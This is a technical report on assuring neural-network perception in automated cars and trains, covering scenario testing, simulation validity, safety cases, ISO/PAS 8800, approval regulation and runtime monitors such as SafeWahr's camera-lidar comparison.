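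Zhao and colleagues treat driving long distances on ordinary roads as a random sample of scenarios, because the car encounters them at their natural frequency. Proving safety this way takes far too many kilometres, but the driving tends to reveal the faults that matter most. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Suppose scenario tests reveal ten such faults, while ordinary driving reveals one that causes a failure every five years. Over 500 years, fixing the ten would prevent one failure, while fixing the single fault would prevent 100.

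This doesn't mean that teams should go back to counting kilometres. If a fault is fatal, a rate of one failure per 500 years of driving by a single car can still be too high for a large fleet. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their models that neither method is always better. Scenario tests can also support an estimate of the remaining risk if the team knows how often each group of scenarios occurs and how the parameters vary within it. Few databases of difficult situations record this, because their makers usually chose the situations for their difficulty.

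### What makes a simulation credible

Most scenarios will run in simulation, because nobody can repeat thousands of near-collisions on a track. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls validating the simulation models a challenge and requires physical tests to check and complement the virtual ones. As with synthetic images, the simulation should be judged by whether the simulated car fails in the same situations as the real car.

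A simulation model may be valid only for some purposes. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a contract for each model that states the conditions in which it is valid. For example, if a brake model is guaranteed only for dry roads up to 60 km/h, software could reject it for a test at 80 km/h in the rain. The paper warns that connected models can also affect each other, so a simulation made entirely of valid models may still give wrong results.

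In the truck demonstration, the sideways docking errors were similar in the simulation and with the model truck after allowing for scale, but the simulated truck tended to stop further from its target lengthwise. The researchers suspect that its greater momentum was responsible and want to adjust the models. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) describes a method that compares what a test needs with what each environment can reproduce. This method then ruled out the simulator for camera tests in low sun because someone had thought of lens flare, which depends on the coating and shape of the real lens. Those tests have to take place outdoors.

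Agreement between simulation and reality in a limited number of tests leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose a team runs 100 randomly chosen scenarios both on a track and in simulation, and the car passes or fails the same ones in both. By the rule of three, the simulation could still be wrong in up to 3 percent of scenarios. Even if the team then runs a million simulated scenarios without a collision, the real car could still crash in about 3 percent of them. Lowering that figure would take more paired tests rather than more simulated runs. Zhao and colleagues offer a first formal measure of how closely simulated and real risk agree, and note that there are still no rigorous methods for converting a simulation's fidelity into a risk.

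Sensor models are the hardest part to check because the errors of interest are rare. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a team has to know how real false alarms are distributed and what causes them before it can judge whether simulated ones are realistic. The same is true of misses, which a team can collect only by labelling huge numbers of real pedestrians.

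## Building the safety case and having it judged

After testing its detector and running thousands of simulated encounters, a team has hundreds of separate results, but none alone shows that the car is safe enough to release. A safety case connects these results in an argument. The team starts with a claim about safety and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a document to support it. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for goals, context and evidence. An assessor can follow each branch down to check what supports it.

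### A small safety case for pedestrian detection

The car in the earlier example brakes if either its camera detector or its lidar detector finds a pedestrian. If the tolerable rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per encounter and the detectors' errors are independent, each detector may dangerously miss one pedestrian in 22,000. The team therefore makes this claim about the camera detector: "Within the operational design domain, the detector dangerously misses at most one pedestrian in 22,000."

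This claim has no definite meaning until the team specifies its context. The domain might be Munich's streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, when there is no snow. A pedestrian is any person outside a closed vehicle, and a miss is dangerous if it lasts so long that the car can no longer stop in time. The context also includes the exact version of the network.

Next, the team asks what must be true for the claim to hold and for the car to be safe as a result.

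| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The test encounters represent the streets where the car will drive | Comparison of the test set with recordings from Munich | Features that nobody has listed are rare or harmless |
| The labels are correct | A second check of a sample | The checkers find the people whom the labellers overlooked |
| The detector stays within the limit in the test | 66,000 labelled encounters without a dangerous miss | No small group has a much higher miss rate |
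| The team has found and reduced the network's weaknesses | Results for darkness, rain, unusual clothing and damaged images | The list of weaknesses is long enough |
| The detector works in the car as it did in the test | Tests with the car's own camera and computer | Cameras in later cars are equally good |
| One miss in 22,000 is low enough | Risk calculation for the whole car | The lidar does not miss the same people |

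The 66,000 encounters follow from the rule of three and are few enough for a team to label. The test is this small only because of the assumption in the last row that the two detectors' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, both detectors will miss about one pedestrian in 2.2 million, which is over 200 times the tolerable rate. The car would then be too dangerous even if the other five sub-claims were true.

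A team that has written this assumption down can look for causes of misses that the two sensors share, add a radar, or narrow the context, for example to daylight. Narrowing the context makes the claim easier to support but adds a sub-claim that the car will recognise dusk and stop driving in time.

### How KI Absicherung organised the work

KI Absicherung built a much larger argument of this kind. Mock, Scholz and colleagues (2021) describe it in *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* as a risk-based approach that supports an assurance case with evidence. They think the main difficulty is that all the parts depend on one another. The risk analysis leads to safety goals and requirements, which affect the specification and the data, and these affect the training and the choice of metrics.

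Different people usually do these jobs, so the project formed teams that brought together the developer of a method, a safety specialist and a test specialist. Suppose the developer has found a way to make the network less sensitive to blur. Working alone, the developer would probably report a better average score on a public benchmark. A test specialist would want to know how the network copes with the blur that this particular camera produces at 50 km/h. The safety specialist would ask which sub-claim the result supports and how large the improvement must be to affect that sub-claim.

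According to *Sichere KI für autonomes Fahren* (2022), KI Absicherung's press release for its closing event, the partners were contributing their results to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800. A team that follows their method must still decide when its evidence is sufficient.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in 2024 and supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers inadequate performance. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, summarise it from the viewpoint of engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Under the standard, a team starts the safety argument and the safety requirements for the AI system at the beginning of development rather than after testing. The team then manages the data, develops the model, analyses how the model could fail, and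 tests it both alone and in the vehicle. Monitoring continues after release.

The standard emphasises links in both directions between safety requirements and data requirements. If the detector has to find people lying in the road, the data must include enough examples of them. If a data requirement has no safety requirement behind it, either the data is unnecessary or someone has failed to record a hazard.

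Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example with a network that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. They start with a general requirement to check the car's location with diverse sensors, and end with nine detailed ones. For example, the network must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

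The engineers chose these numbers as a proof of concept, and they do not fit together well. The network produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 percent would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement also limits false classifications to one in ten hours. The engineers also mention a possible target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so at most one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to such an event. The engineers propose measuring the remaining risk and tightening the requirements until it meets the target, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Raising the threshold helps only if the network is less confident when it is wrong.

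A manufacturer that follows the standard still has to choose the acceptable risk, the metrics and their limits, the remedies, and the amount of evidence, and it has to design the system around the network. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe the standard's guidance on this design as generic and say that each application needs its own.

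A team first has to decide whether the component belongs in the safety case. When Abbaspour and colleagues applied ISO 26262's hazard classes to the accidental activation of hands-off driving, the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability were all medium or low. This put the hazard in the class "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs a further risk assessment because it can injure people and the driver cannot always prevent this. A team that looked only at the first rating could leave the network out of its safety analysis. This is less likely in a highly automated car, where no driver is watching. A pedestrian detector in city traffic would get the highest ratings for severity, exposure and lack of control, which put it in the strictest class, D.

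### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, so researchers have few to study. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) therefore built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the software and the safety case for its neural network. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately minimal.

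The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. In its first three stages, engineers define the scope, derive safety requirements for the network, and collect three separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification. In the last three, they train the network, verify it on data that had no influence on the training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage after the first ends with its own argument, and together the stages produce 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. The team's safety case became large even though it covered a minimal domain.

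Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient for the network in SMIRK. They developed the system themselves, so their judgment is not independent, and it applies to simulated streets. Their case goes further than most research on pedestrian detection in one respect, because they tested whether the car brakes as well as whether the network finds people in images.

They also report that training on simulated images made the work harder than expected, particularly by limiting the value of the negative examples, those without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects somebody has modelled. If it has no statues, posters or shop-window dummies, a network can complete the test without a false alarm and still brake for them on a real street.

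The team also found that choosing the formula for selecting among trained networks involves a safety decision. Suppose network A misses 1.0 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 0.4 percent of images, while network B misses 1.5 percent and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent. If the formula adds the two error rates, A has the lower total, 1.4 against 1.6. If false alarms count double, B has the lower total, 1.7 against 1.8. Whoever sets the weights decides how to trade missed pedestrians against needless emergency stops, and Borg and colleagues advise project teams to agree on that trade-off. They also recommend internal training in how to evaluate object detection, because the metrics are not intuitive.

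### safe.trAIn, an argument for driverless trains

From January 2022 to March 2025, the German project safe.trAIn tried a similar approach on regional trains that would run without staff on board. A train follows fixed tracks, but needs to detect obstacles much further away than a car does because it takes longer to stop.

Thomas and Conrad describe the five pillars of the project's argument. The developers adapt their processes to perception, build unconventional forms of redundancy into the system, and work out what causes the network's behaviour. They test with real and simulated data, and the train monitors its perception in operation.

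The project considered it acceptable for the safety function to fail in 1 percent of the situations in which the train needs it. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show this, compared with 66,000 for one of the two detectors in the car above. Whether 1 percent is strict or lenient depends on how often a dangerous obstacle appears. If a train meets one every ten hours, the function fails once in 1,000 hours, which matches a simple assumption sometimes made about human drivers. With one obstacle every 1,000 hours, it fails once in 100,000 hours.

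The human benchmark is in dispute. Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis of railway accidents which found that even in good visibility, drivers could avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles. By that standard, a perception system could be much less reliable than the target requires and still improve on human drivers. They want better data before anyone lowers the target, and the authorities and the public would have to accept the lower target.

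In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report on Fraunhofer's part of the work. At the start, the partners checked which safety aspects their existing metrics covered and found very few metrics for explainability. Later, a tool for inspecting results by their content showed that a detector performed poorly in inner-city areas. The engineers could report this to the network's developers or remove such areas from the operating domain. Either would close the gap in the safety argument, but if the areas were removed, the railway would need another solution for city centres.

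Fraunhofer also developed a method for finding objects that nobody had included in the domain. It needs only five to ten example images of each expected type of object, and flags everything that does not resemble them. On recordings from a railway test site, it flagged a person, a car and a shopping trolley on or near the tracks. It also flagged a small signal between the tracks. Weiß and colleagues count that flag as correct because signals were not on the list of expected objects. But a train that braked for the signal would be making an unjustified emergency stop, which it is supposed to avoid.

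Railway assessors have traditionally looked at source code. They usually ask which requirement a line of code implements and what proportion of the code the tests have run. With a neural network, nobody can trace individual weights to requirements, and full code coverage shows almost nothing because a single random image can run nearly all of the code.

Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many "micro-domains", each with its own requirement and tests. An assessor could then see, for example, whether the team has tested for people beside the track at dusk in the rain. This approach requires more testing. To show a failure rate below 1 percent in each of 1,000 micro-domains, a team would need 300,000 successful trials instead of 300. Even with such measures, Thomas and Conrad expect a single network to reach only a low level of assurance, so other components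 that check the network have to provide the rest.

### When a tidy argument is wrong

A tree of claims can look complete and still leave out a step. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show this with a detector whose boxes sometimes fail to cover the whole pedestrian. To compensate, they measure how much larger the boxes must be to cover the labels in the training images, and the software enlarges every box by the largest factors while the car drives. In their example, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

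The argument for enlarging the detector's boxes seems convincing. The enlarged boxes cover the labels on all training images, and the detector behaves on the road as it does on those images, so the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road.

Cheng and colleagues translated these statements into formal logic and tried to derive the conclusion with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The derivation failed because the statements did not include the claim that the labels cover the pedestrians. If a labeller leaves someone's arm out of the label, a box can cover the label but not the arm. After they added the missing claim, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C then A covers C, the proof succeeded.

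The exercise also revealed a problem with intersection over union, a common metric. Enlarging a box that matches the label exactly lowers its score from 1 to 1 / (1.9 · 1.2) = 0.44. A test that requires 0.5 would count the enlarged box as a miss, although a car that stays out of that box cannot hit the pedestrian.

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Cheng and colleagues assume that the detector behaves the same on the road as in training. They call this assumption "extremely strong" and chose it to keep the example simple. No real detector meets it. The small safety case above would also have passed a formal check if the team had listed the independence of the two sensors as a premise. But a formal argument requires the team to state that premise, so an assessor can ask for evidence.

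### Adding up doubts

Most evidence about neural networks is partial, and assessors have no agreed way to combine it. Suppose a team has a confidence cᵢ in each of its sub-claims, all of which must be true. Its confidence C that they are all true can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ)) ≤ C ≤ min(cᵢ)

With 95 percent confidence in each of the six sub-claims in the table, C is between 70 and 95 percent, and it is 74 percent if the doubts are independent. With twenty sub-claims at the same confidence, the range is 0 to 95 percent. An assessor who does not know how the doubts are related learns very little from the individual figures.

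When several pieces of evidence in a safety case support the same claim, a team can easily count the same information twice. Suppose a safe detector would pass a certain test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 10 percent. An assessor who initially considers both equally likely should be 90 percent confident that the detector is safe after one pass. A second pass in an independent test raises this to almost 99 percent. But if the second test uses nearly the same images, the confidence should stay at about 90 percent.

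Some researchers combine evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, which leaves part of the belief unassigned when the evidence is inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues show that this cannot repair a gap in the logic. In their example, a team that was 100 percent confident in both original premises would calculate 100 percent confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion does not follow without the missing claim about the labels. They therefore treat the calculated confidence as an upper limit.

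Thomas and Conrad still see a practical use for such figures. They want teams to manage uncertainty explicitly and use it to guide development. If a team is 99 percent confident in five sub-claims and 70 percent confident in the sixth, its overall confidence is between 65 and 70 percent. Raising the five to 99.9 percent would hardly change this, so the team should work on the sixth. The calculation is useful even if the 70 percent is only roughly right. It would be a poor basis for approval, though, because the confidence figure for a claim like "our list of weaknesses is long enough" comes from expert judgment and no test can confirm it.

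### Looking for reasons why the car is not safe

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, and tend to collect evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to counteract this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method adds "defeaters", or counter-arguments, to the usual claims and evidence. The team has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also has "side claims", which justify a step in the reasoning. The statement about labels missing from the previous example would be a side claim.

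For the small safety case, a defeater might be that both detectors miss people on mobility scooters because the team recorded the training data for both on the same streets. The team can look for mobility scooters in the data and test both detectors on them. If both fail, the team has found a shared weakness before the release. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

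Finding the right defeaters is the hard part. Chen and colleagues offer a framework that splits development into phases and then applies six categories borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the detector, a team considering "people" might ask whether tired labellers miss more pedestrians at the end of a shift. They intend the framework to make safety cases complete. It can reveal that a team has written nothing about measurement, but a team that has written about measurement may still have missed the decisive problem. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's unsolved difficulties.

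Teams can get more defeaters with less work by generating them automatically. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions several attempts to do this with large language models. Unlike the team, a model has no stake in the product's release, but its suggestions may repeat problems already known from other safety cases.

### Contracts with measured fulfilment

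Safe AI Engineering is the successor to KI Absicherung. According to Fraunhofer IKS, which jointly leads this part of the project, the partners plan to derive safety requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards and write them as formal contracts for individual components and for the whole function. They then want to measure how far each contract is fulfilled and how confident they can be in the safety argument.

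The engineers in KI Absicherung had already proposed such contracts, and measuring how far they are fulfilled is new. A measured degree of fulfilment would give an assessor more information than a yes or no, but only if its meaning is clear. If a contract covers ten types of scenario and the detector meets its limit in nine, one could call the contract 90 percent fulfilled, even though the tenth might be children at dusk. A contract could also be 90 percent fulfilled because the detector narrowly misses its limit in every type of scenario, which would need a different remedy.

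The project scheduled its midterm event for 16 September 2026 in Hannover, under the question "Are we Ready for Safe AI in Real-World Use?". IAA TRANSPORTATION's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event* announced talks, demonstrations and the latest research findings but gave no measured results. It is still unclear whether an assessor outside the consortium would find the project's contracts convincing.

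### When one network drives the car

All these arguments depend on the car having a pedestrian detector. If an end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering and braking or a planned path, most of the small safety case no longer applies, because there may be no list of detected people to test. There may also be no labels to check, because the training data may consist of what human drivers did.

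Testers can still observe whether the car brakes. They can run a scenario twice in simulation, once with a pedestrian and once without. If the car brakes only when she is there, it has probably reacted to her. If it brakes both times, the test gives no evidence that it would have detected her. Such pairs give a kind of miss rate for the complete system, but each one requires a full simulated drive, and the simulated images must be realistic enough for the network.

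The team also loses the option of dividing the risk budget. To show by driving that the whole system stays within the earlier limit of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per kilometre, the team would need to cover 7.5 billion kilometres without a death. This is half the distance needed for perception alone, but the team can no longer reduce it by arguing that two separate detectors rarely miss the same person.

One option is to put a detector back. Thomas and Conrad's list of designs for safety-critical systems includes pairs in which one component does the task and another checks it. An end-to-end network could drive, while a separate pedestrian detector with its own sensor brakes if the network fails to. The safety case could then focus on the detector, although one that brakes too often would itself cause accidents.

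End-to-end driving systems lack validated standards, according to Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, a British developer of such systems. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on compliance alone and needs its own safety argument.

Yu and colleagues have tried to write a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that combines vision, language and action in one model. It drives from camera images, follows written instructions and comments on what it is doing. Instructions create a new hazard, because a passenger could tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. They listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as turning at an intersection, overtaking and reversing. From these, they developed two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

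The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The stated context limits this claim to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The paper shows how to structure such an argument but does not report how often SimLingo obeys dangerous instructions, so an assessor could not yet judge whether the claim is true.

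The difficulty with perception also arises here, because whether "reverse" is a dangerous instruction depends on whether someone is behind the car. SimLingo can reject the instruction for the right reason only if it has detected that person. The safety case covers this with a general goal that the system processes camera information properly. In a modular car, a team would support that goal with the detector's miss rate. SimLingo's commentary might help, since a comment about a pedestrian suggests that the network has detected one. But the comment and the braking are separate outputs, so a team would have to show that they agree.

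The researchers' proposed procedure for building the case also encourages confirmation bias, which Assurance 2.0 is supposed to prevent. It involves searching the system's documentation for suitable support for each lowest-level goal, but includes no search for evidence against the goal. One of the goals is partly based on scoring in the CARLA simulator. The car should accept safe instructions partly to avoid "accruing too many penalty points", which has no direct connection with safety on a road.

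### What an approval authority examines

Someone outside the company may have the power to reject its safety case. In the European Union, an approval authority decides whether a type of vehicle may be sold, usually with the help of a testing organisation. According to SafeTRANS, newer approaches and regulations put less emphasis on the classic safety case and more on the operational design domain, scenario tests in simulation and on the road, and data collection after launch.

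The UN's assessment method, NATM, reflects this change. The safety case matters most in its audit of the manufacturer, where the authority examines whether the manufacturer has identified and dealt with the hazards and has the processes to keep the vehicle safe. The UN body responsible for vehicle regulations has been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that builds on NATM and includes assessment of the safety case and the manufacturer's safety management, among other things.

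The EU adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer submits a safety concept, and the authority assesses it, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulation is credible. The regulation gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, this is 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre, half the rate for human drivers in Germany in 2019. Manufacturers may use a different criterion if they can justify it. The regulation does not break the figure down into a miss rate for pedestrians.

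An authority can reject a weak argument. It may grant approval only if the vehicle meets the requirements, and the EU's general law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, obliges it to refuse even a compliant vehicle that presents a serious risk to safety. How readily an assessor would reject a safety case for a neural network is harder to predict. An assessor can easily object to a missing sub-claim or a test set without night scenes. But if a manufacturer claims that its camera and lidar almost never miss the same people, and supports this with a plausible physical argument and a few million kilometres of driving, the assessor may doubt the claim but will have no data to disprove it. The burden of proof lies with the manufacturer, so the assessor could ask for more evidence, but no rule specifies how much would be enough.

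## Monitoring the function in service and validating it again

Once an authority has approved the car, a large fleet soon meets more pedestrians than any test set contains. But nobody labels the camera recordings, so the car cannot count the pedestrians it misses. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks during the drive whether the detector's output can be trusted, and later search data from the whole fleet for errors. They use what they find to update the network, and after each update they have to determine how much of the earlier proof of safety still holds.

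### Signs that perception has failed

A monitor can't check the function's output against what is really in front of the car, so it relies on signs that often accompany errors. One such sign is an input unlike the training data. AutoDevSafeOps, a German research project on safe software updates that ran for three years from October 2022, developed a network called AURORA to recognise such inputs. Klöss, Bohara and colleagues describe it in *MANNHEIM* (2025), the project's final report. Part of the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy serves as a warning. The classifier uses the same list, so the car doesn't have to run a second network.

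AURORA reached an AUROC of 91 percent on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. This means that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one 91 percent of the time. The share of unfamiliar images that the monitor catches is a separate figure, which depends on how many false alarms the team accepts. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10 percent of familiar images would catch 73 percent of unfamiliar ones, and a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent would catch 12 percent.

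The detector can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make an error on a familiar one. For example, it may find a man in a diving suit but miss a woman in a dark coat, even though her image resembles thousands in the training data.

Low confidence is another sign, and the uncertainty estimation methods described earlier can measure it. This helps with doubtful detections, but when the network misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no box and therefore no confidence value to check.

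A monitor can also check for physically impossible movements. If a pedestrian's position jumps two metres between frames a thirtieth of a second apart, the implied speed is 60 metres per second. The check needs some tolerance, since an error of only 20 centimetres between two frames adds 6 metres per second, about the speed of a fast runner. Over half a second, the same error adds only 0.4 metres per second, so measuring over a longer interval is more precise.

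Finally, two sensors may disagree about what is there. The German project SafeWahr built its monitor on this sign.

### SafeWahr's comparison of camera and lidar

The SafeWahr project, which ended in September 2024, developed two monitors. The situation monitor checks whether the car is in a kind of situation that its developers had considered, and the function monitor checks whether perception is working. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* describes the function monitor and its first test. TU Clausthal's *Successful Completion of the SafeWahr Project* lists the engineering company AVL, Intel Deutschland and TÜV Rheinland among the project's partners.

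One network processes camera data and another lidar data. Each produces a list of objects with their class, size, distance and confidence. The monitor uses the car's speed, steering angle and braking ability to calculate a zone around the car that extends in the direction of travel, and ignores everything outside it. For each object in the zone, it searches the other list for a match. Two objects match if their class, distance, width and height differ by less than the limits that engineers derive from a hazard analysis. If an object has no match, the monitor reports that perception is inconsistent.

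The two sensors deliver data at different rates, so one sensor's detection of an object may arrive slightly later than the other's. The published algorithm therefore treats an unmatched object as an inconsistency only after a time limit. If the limit were 0.3 seconds, for example, a car at 50 km/h would travel 4.2 metres before the monitor reacted.

The researchers tested the monitor on a 1:8 scale model car, with a wooden dummy as the pedestrian. A lidar camera and a stereo camera supplied the data, and both networks were small YOLO Nano detectors. Neither the car nor the objects moved.

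| Scene | Lidar camera | Stereo camera | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy outside the zone | Detected | Missed | Consistent |
| Dummy inside the zone | Detected | Missed | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the zone | Detected | Detected | Consistent |

All three results were as intended, which shows that the comparison works in principle. They do not establish how reliable the monitor is, because three correct results are also compatible with a monitor that fails up to 63 percent of the time. The researchers call the evaluation qualitative and plan tests with moving objects.

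The three scenes also leave out the most dangerous case, in which both networks miss the dummy. Both lists would then be empty, and the algorithm treats two empty lists as consistent. Even in the second scene, the monitor would add little protection in a car that brakes whenever either sensor detects a pedestrian, because the lidar detection alone would trigger the brakes. In such a car, the monitor would mainly be useful for revealing that the camera had started to miss people, perhaps because of a dirty lens, before the lidar missed one too.

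### What a monitor gains and what it costs

If m is the rate of dangerous misses and the monitor catches a share c of them in time, the remaining rate is

m′ = m · (1 − c)

A monitor that catches 90 percent of dangerous misses therefore lowers their rate only tenfold. If a detector dangerously misses one pedestrian in a million, the car with the monitor misses one in ten million, which is still 50 times the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ from the earlier example. To reach that rate, the monitor would have to catch 99.8 percent of the detector's dangerous misses. As with redundant sensors, proving this would take as many encounters as testing the whole system directly, about 1.5 billion.

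False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it checks perception once a second and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks, it intervenes without cause

3,600 · 0.001 = 3.6 times an hour

If the monitor checked all thirty frames a second at the same false alarm rate, it would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Real misses are far rarer. At 50 km/h, with one critical encounter every 10 kilometres, the detector in this example dangerously misses someone once in 200,000 hours. The monitor would raise about 800,000 false alarms for every miss it caught.

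The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only once in about 280,000 hours. But low sun or spray may cause false alarms for minutes at a time. Waiting also delays the response by two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres, so the response would come too late to help a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans.

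A mild response makes false alarms more tolerable. If the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h at the first alarm, its stopping distance falls from 19 metres to less than 9, under the braking assumptions used earlier. Passengers would be annoyed if this happened several times an hour, but slowing down is much less dangerous than an emergency stop.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Many automated systems respond to a serious problem by braking to a standstill. This is often reasonable on a city street, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. The SafeWahr researchers give high-speed driving as an example of a situation with no immediately available safe state. A Level 4 car may also have no driver to take over.

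Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one in 100,000 needless stops on a motorway leads to a death. A car at 100 km/h that stopped needlessly 3.6 times an hour would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per kilometre, hundreds of times the rate on German motorways in 2019. A monitor with a good detection rate could therefore make the car much more dangerous than having no monitor, if it caused this many needless stops.

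The car therefore needs a fallback that can keep driving for a while. It might hold its lane using radar and a map, slow down gradually and head for the hard shoulder or the next exit. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The fallback has an easier task than the normal system and does it only briefly. If it fails once in 1,000 hours of driving and needs one minute to bring the car to safety, it fails once in 60,000 uses. But it takes over when something has gone wrong with perception, often in heavy rain or fog, and those conditions may affect it too. If they make it a hundred times less reliable, it fails once in 600 uses.

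Choosing where to stop also requires perception. During a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, a Waymo car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, as a passenger recounts in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A service agent had to reverse the car out remotely. Such help can free a stranded car, but it usually comes after the fallback has failed.

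SafeWahr's researchers left designing the car's reaction for later work. AutoDevSafeOps developed a software architecture that switches to a safe operating mode when it detects unsafe behaviour. How well this works still depends on the quality of the detection and of the mode it switches to.

### Finding the misses that the car did not notice

A car records far more data than it can send to its maker. AutoDevSafeOps proposes adaptive monitoring, in which the car normally transmits little and keeps recent data in a buffer. If a component violates its contract, the written limits on its behaviour, the car records in more detail and saves the buffer so that engineers can see what happened before the problem. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, no component violates its contract, and the car overwrites the buffered data.

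Some of these misses can be found later. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 12 metres, engineers can trace her back through the recording. If she was clearly visible from 40 metres away, the detector missed her for 28 metres, or 60 frames at 50 km/h. A large network in a data centre can do much of this work, since it has more time than the car and can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. This still requires some detector to find her at least once.

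Other evidence comes from outside the car's perception. A contact sensor can register a bump, a passenger can report a near miss, and another car in the fleet may have detected a pedestrian whom the first one missed. Police reports and insurance claims reveal collisions that the car failed to log. A team can check the car's assessment of the weather against rain gauges or snow reports. Engineers used to be able to compare what the software would have done with what a human driver did, but a robotaxi has no driver whose braking could reveal that the software overlooked someone.

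All these sources are selective, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate, and the fleet also has to save some recordings at random. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and save one random ten-second clip per hour. They would save 14.6 million clips a year, of which perhaps one in ten would show a pedestrian. If people find no dangerous miss in these 1.46 million encounters, the rate is probably below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. This is a useful check on a single detector, but it is a thousand times too coarse to test the earlier limit on the complete car. Labelling one image from each of the 14.6 million clips, at five minutes per image, would take about 760 person-years.

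A fleet operator needs a rule for how monitoring treats missing data. Klöss and colleagues report the results of one simulated drive, checked by a tool for ADORe, the German Aerospace Center's open-source driving software. The drive passed three of the seven checks and failed three, and the check on time to collision produced no result. The drive failed the speed check although the car never exceeded 9.9 metres per second and the limit was 13.9, possibly because the speed was missing from 31 of the 865 recorded states. An operator who counts gaps as failures will have engineers investigating harmless ones, but ignoring gaps can make a drive with a broken sensor look safe.

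### From an indicator to the safety case

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both require manufacturers to watch for safety problems after release. The American standard UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a metric and a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

In the small safety case above, the camera detector may dangerously miss at most one pedestrian in 22,000. Over 220,000 encounters, a detector at this limit would produce ten such misses on average. If the team sets the alarm threshold at 16 misses, a detector at the limit reaches it by chance in about 5 percent of such periods, and one that has become twice as bad reaches it in about 84 percent. These figures hold only if the team finds every miss. If it finds only half, a detector that is twice as bad looks acceptable.

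A safety case can contain hundreds of claims, so teams have to choose which ones to monitor. Klöss and colleagues propose asking experts to rate each claim from 0 to 1 twice, once for how far they agree with it (D) and once for how well informed they are (K). The method converts the ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = D − (1 − K)/2

disbelief = (1 + K)/2 − D

uncertainty = 1 − K

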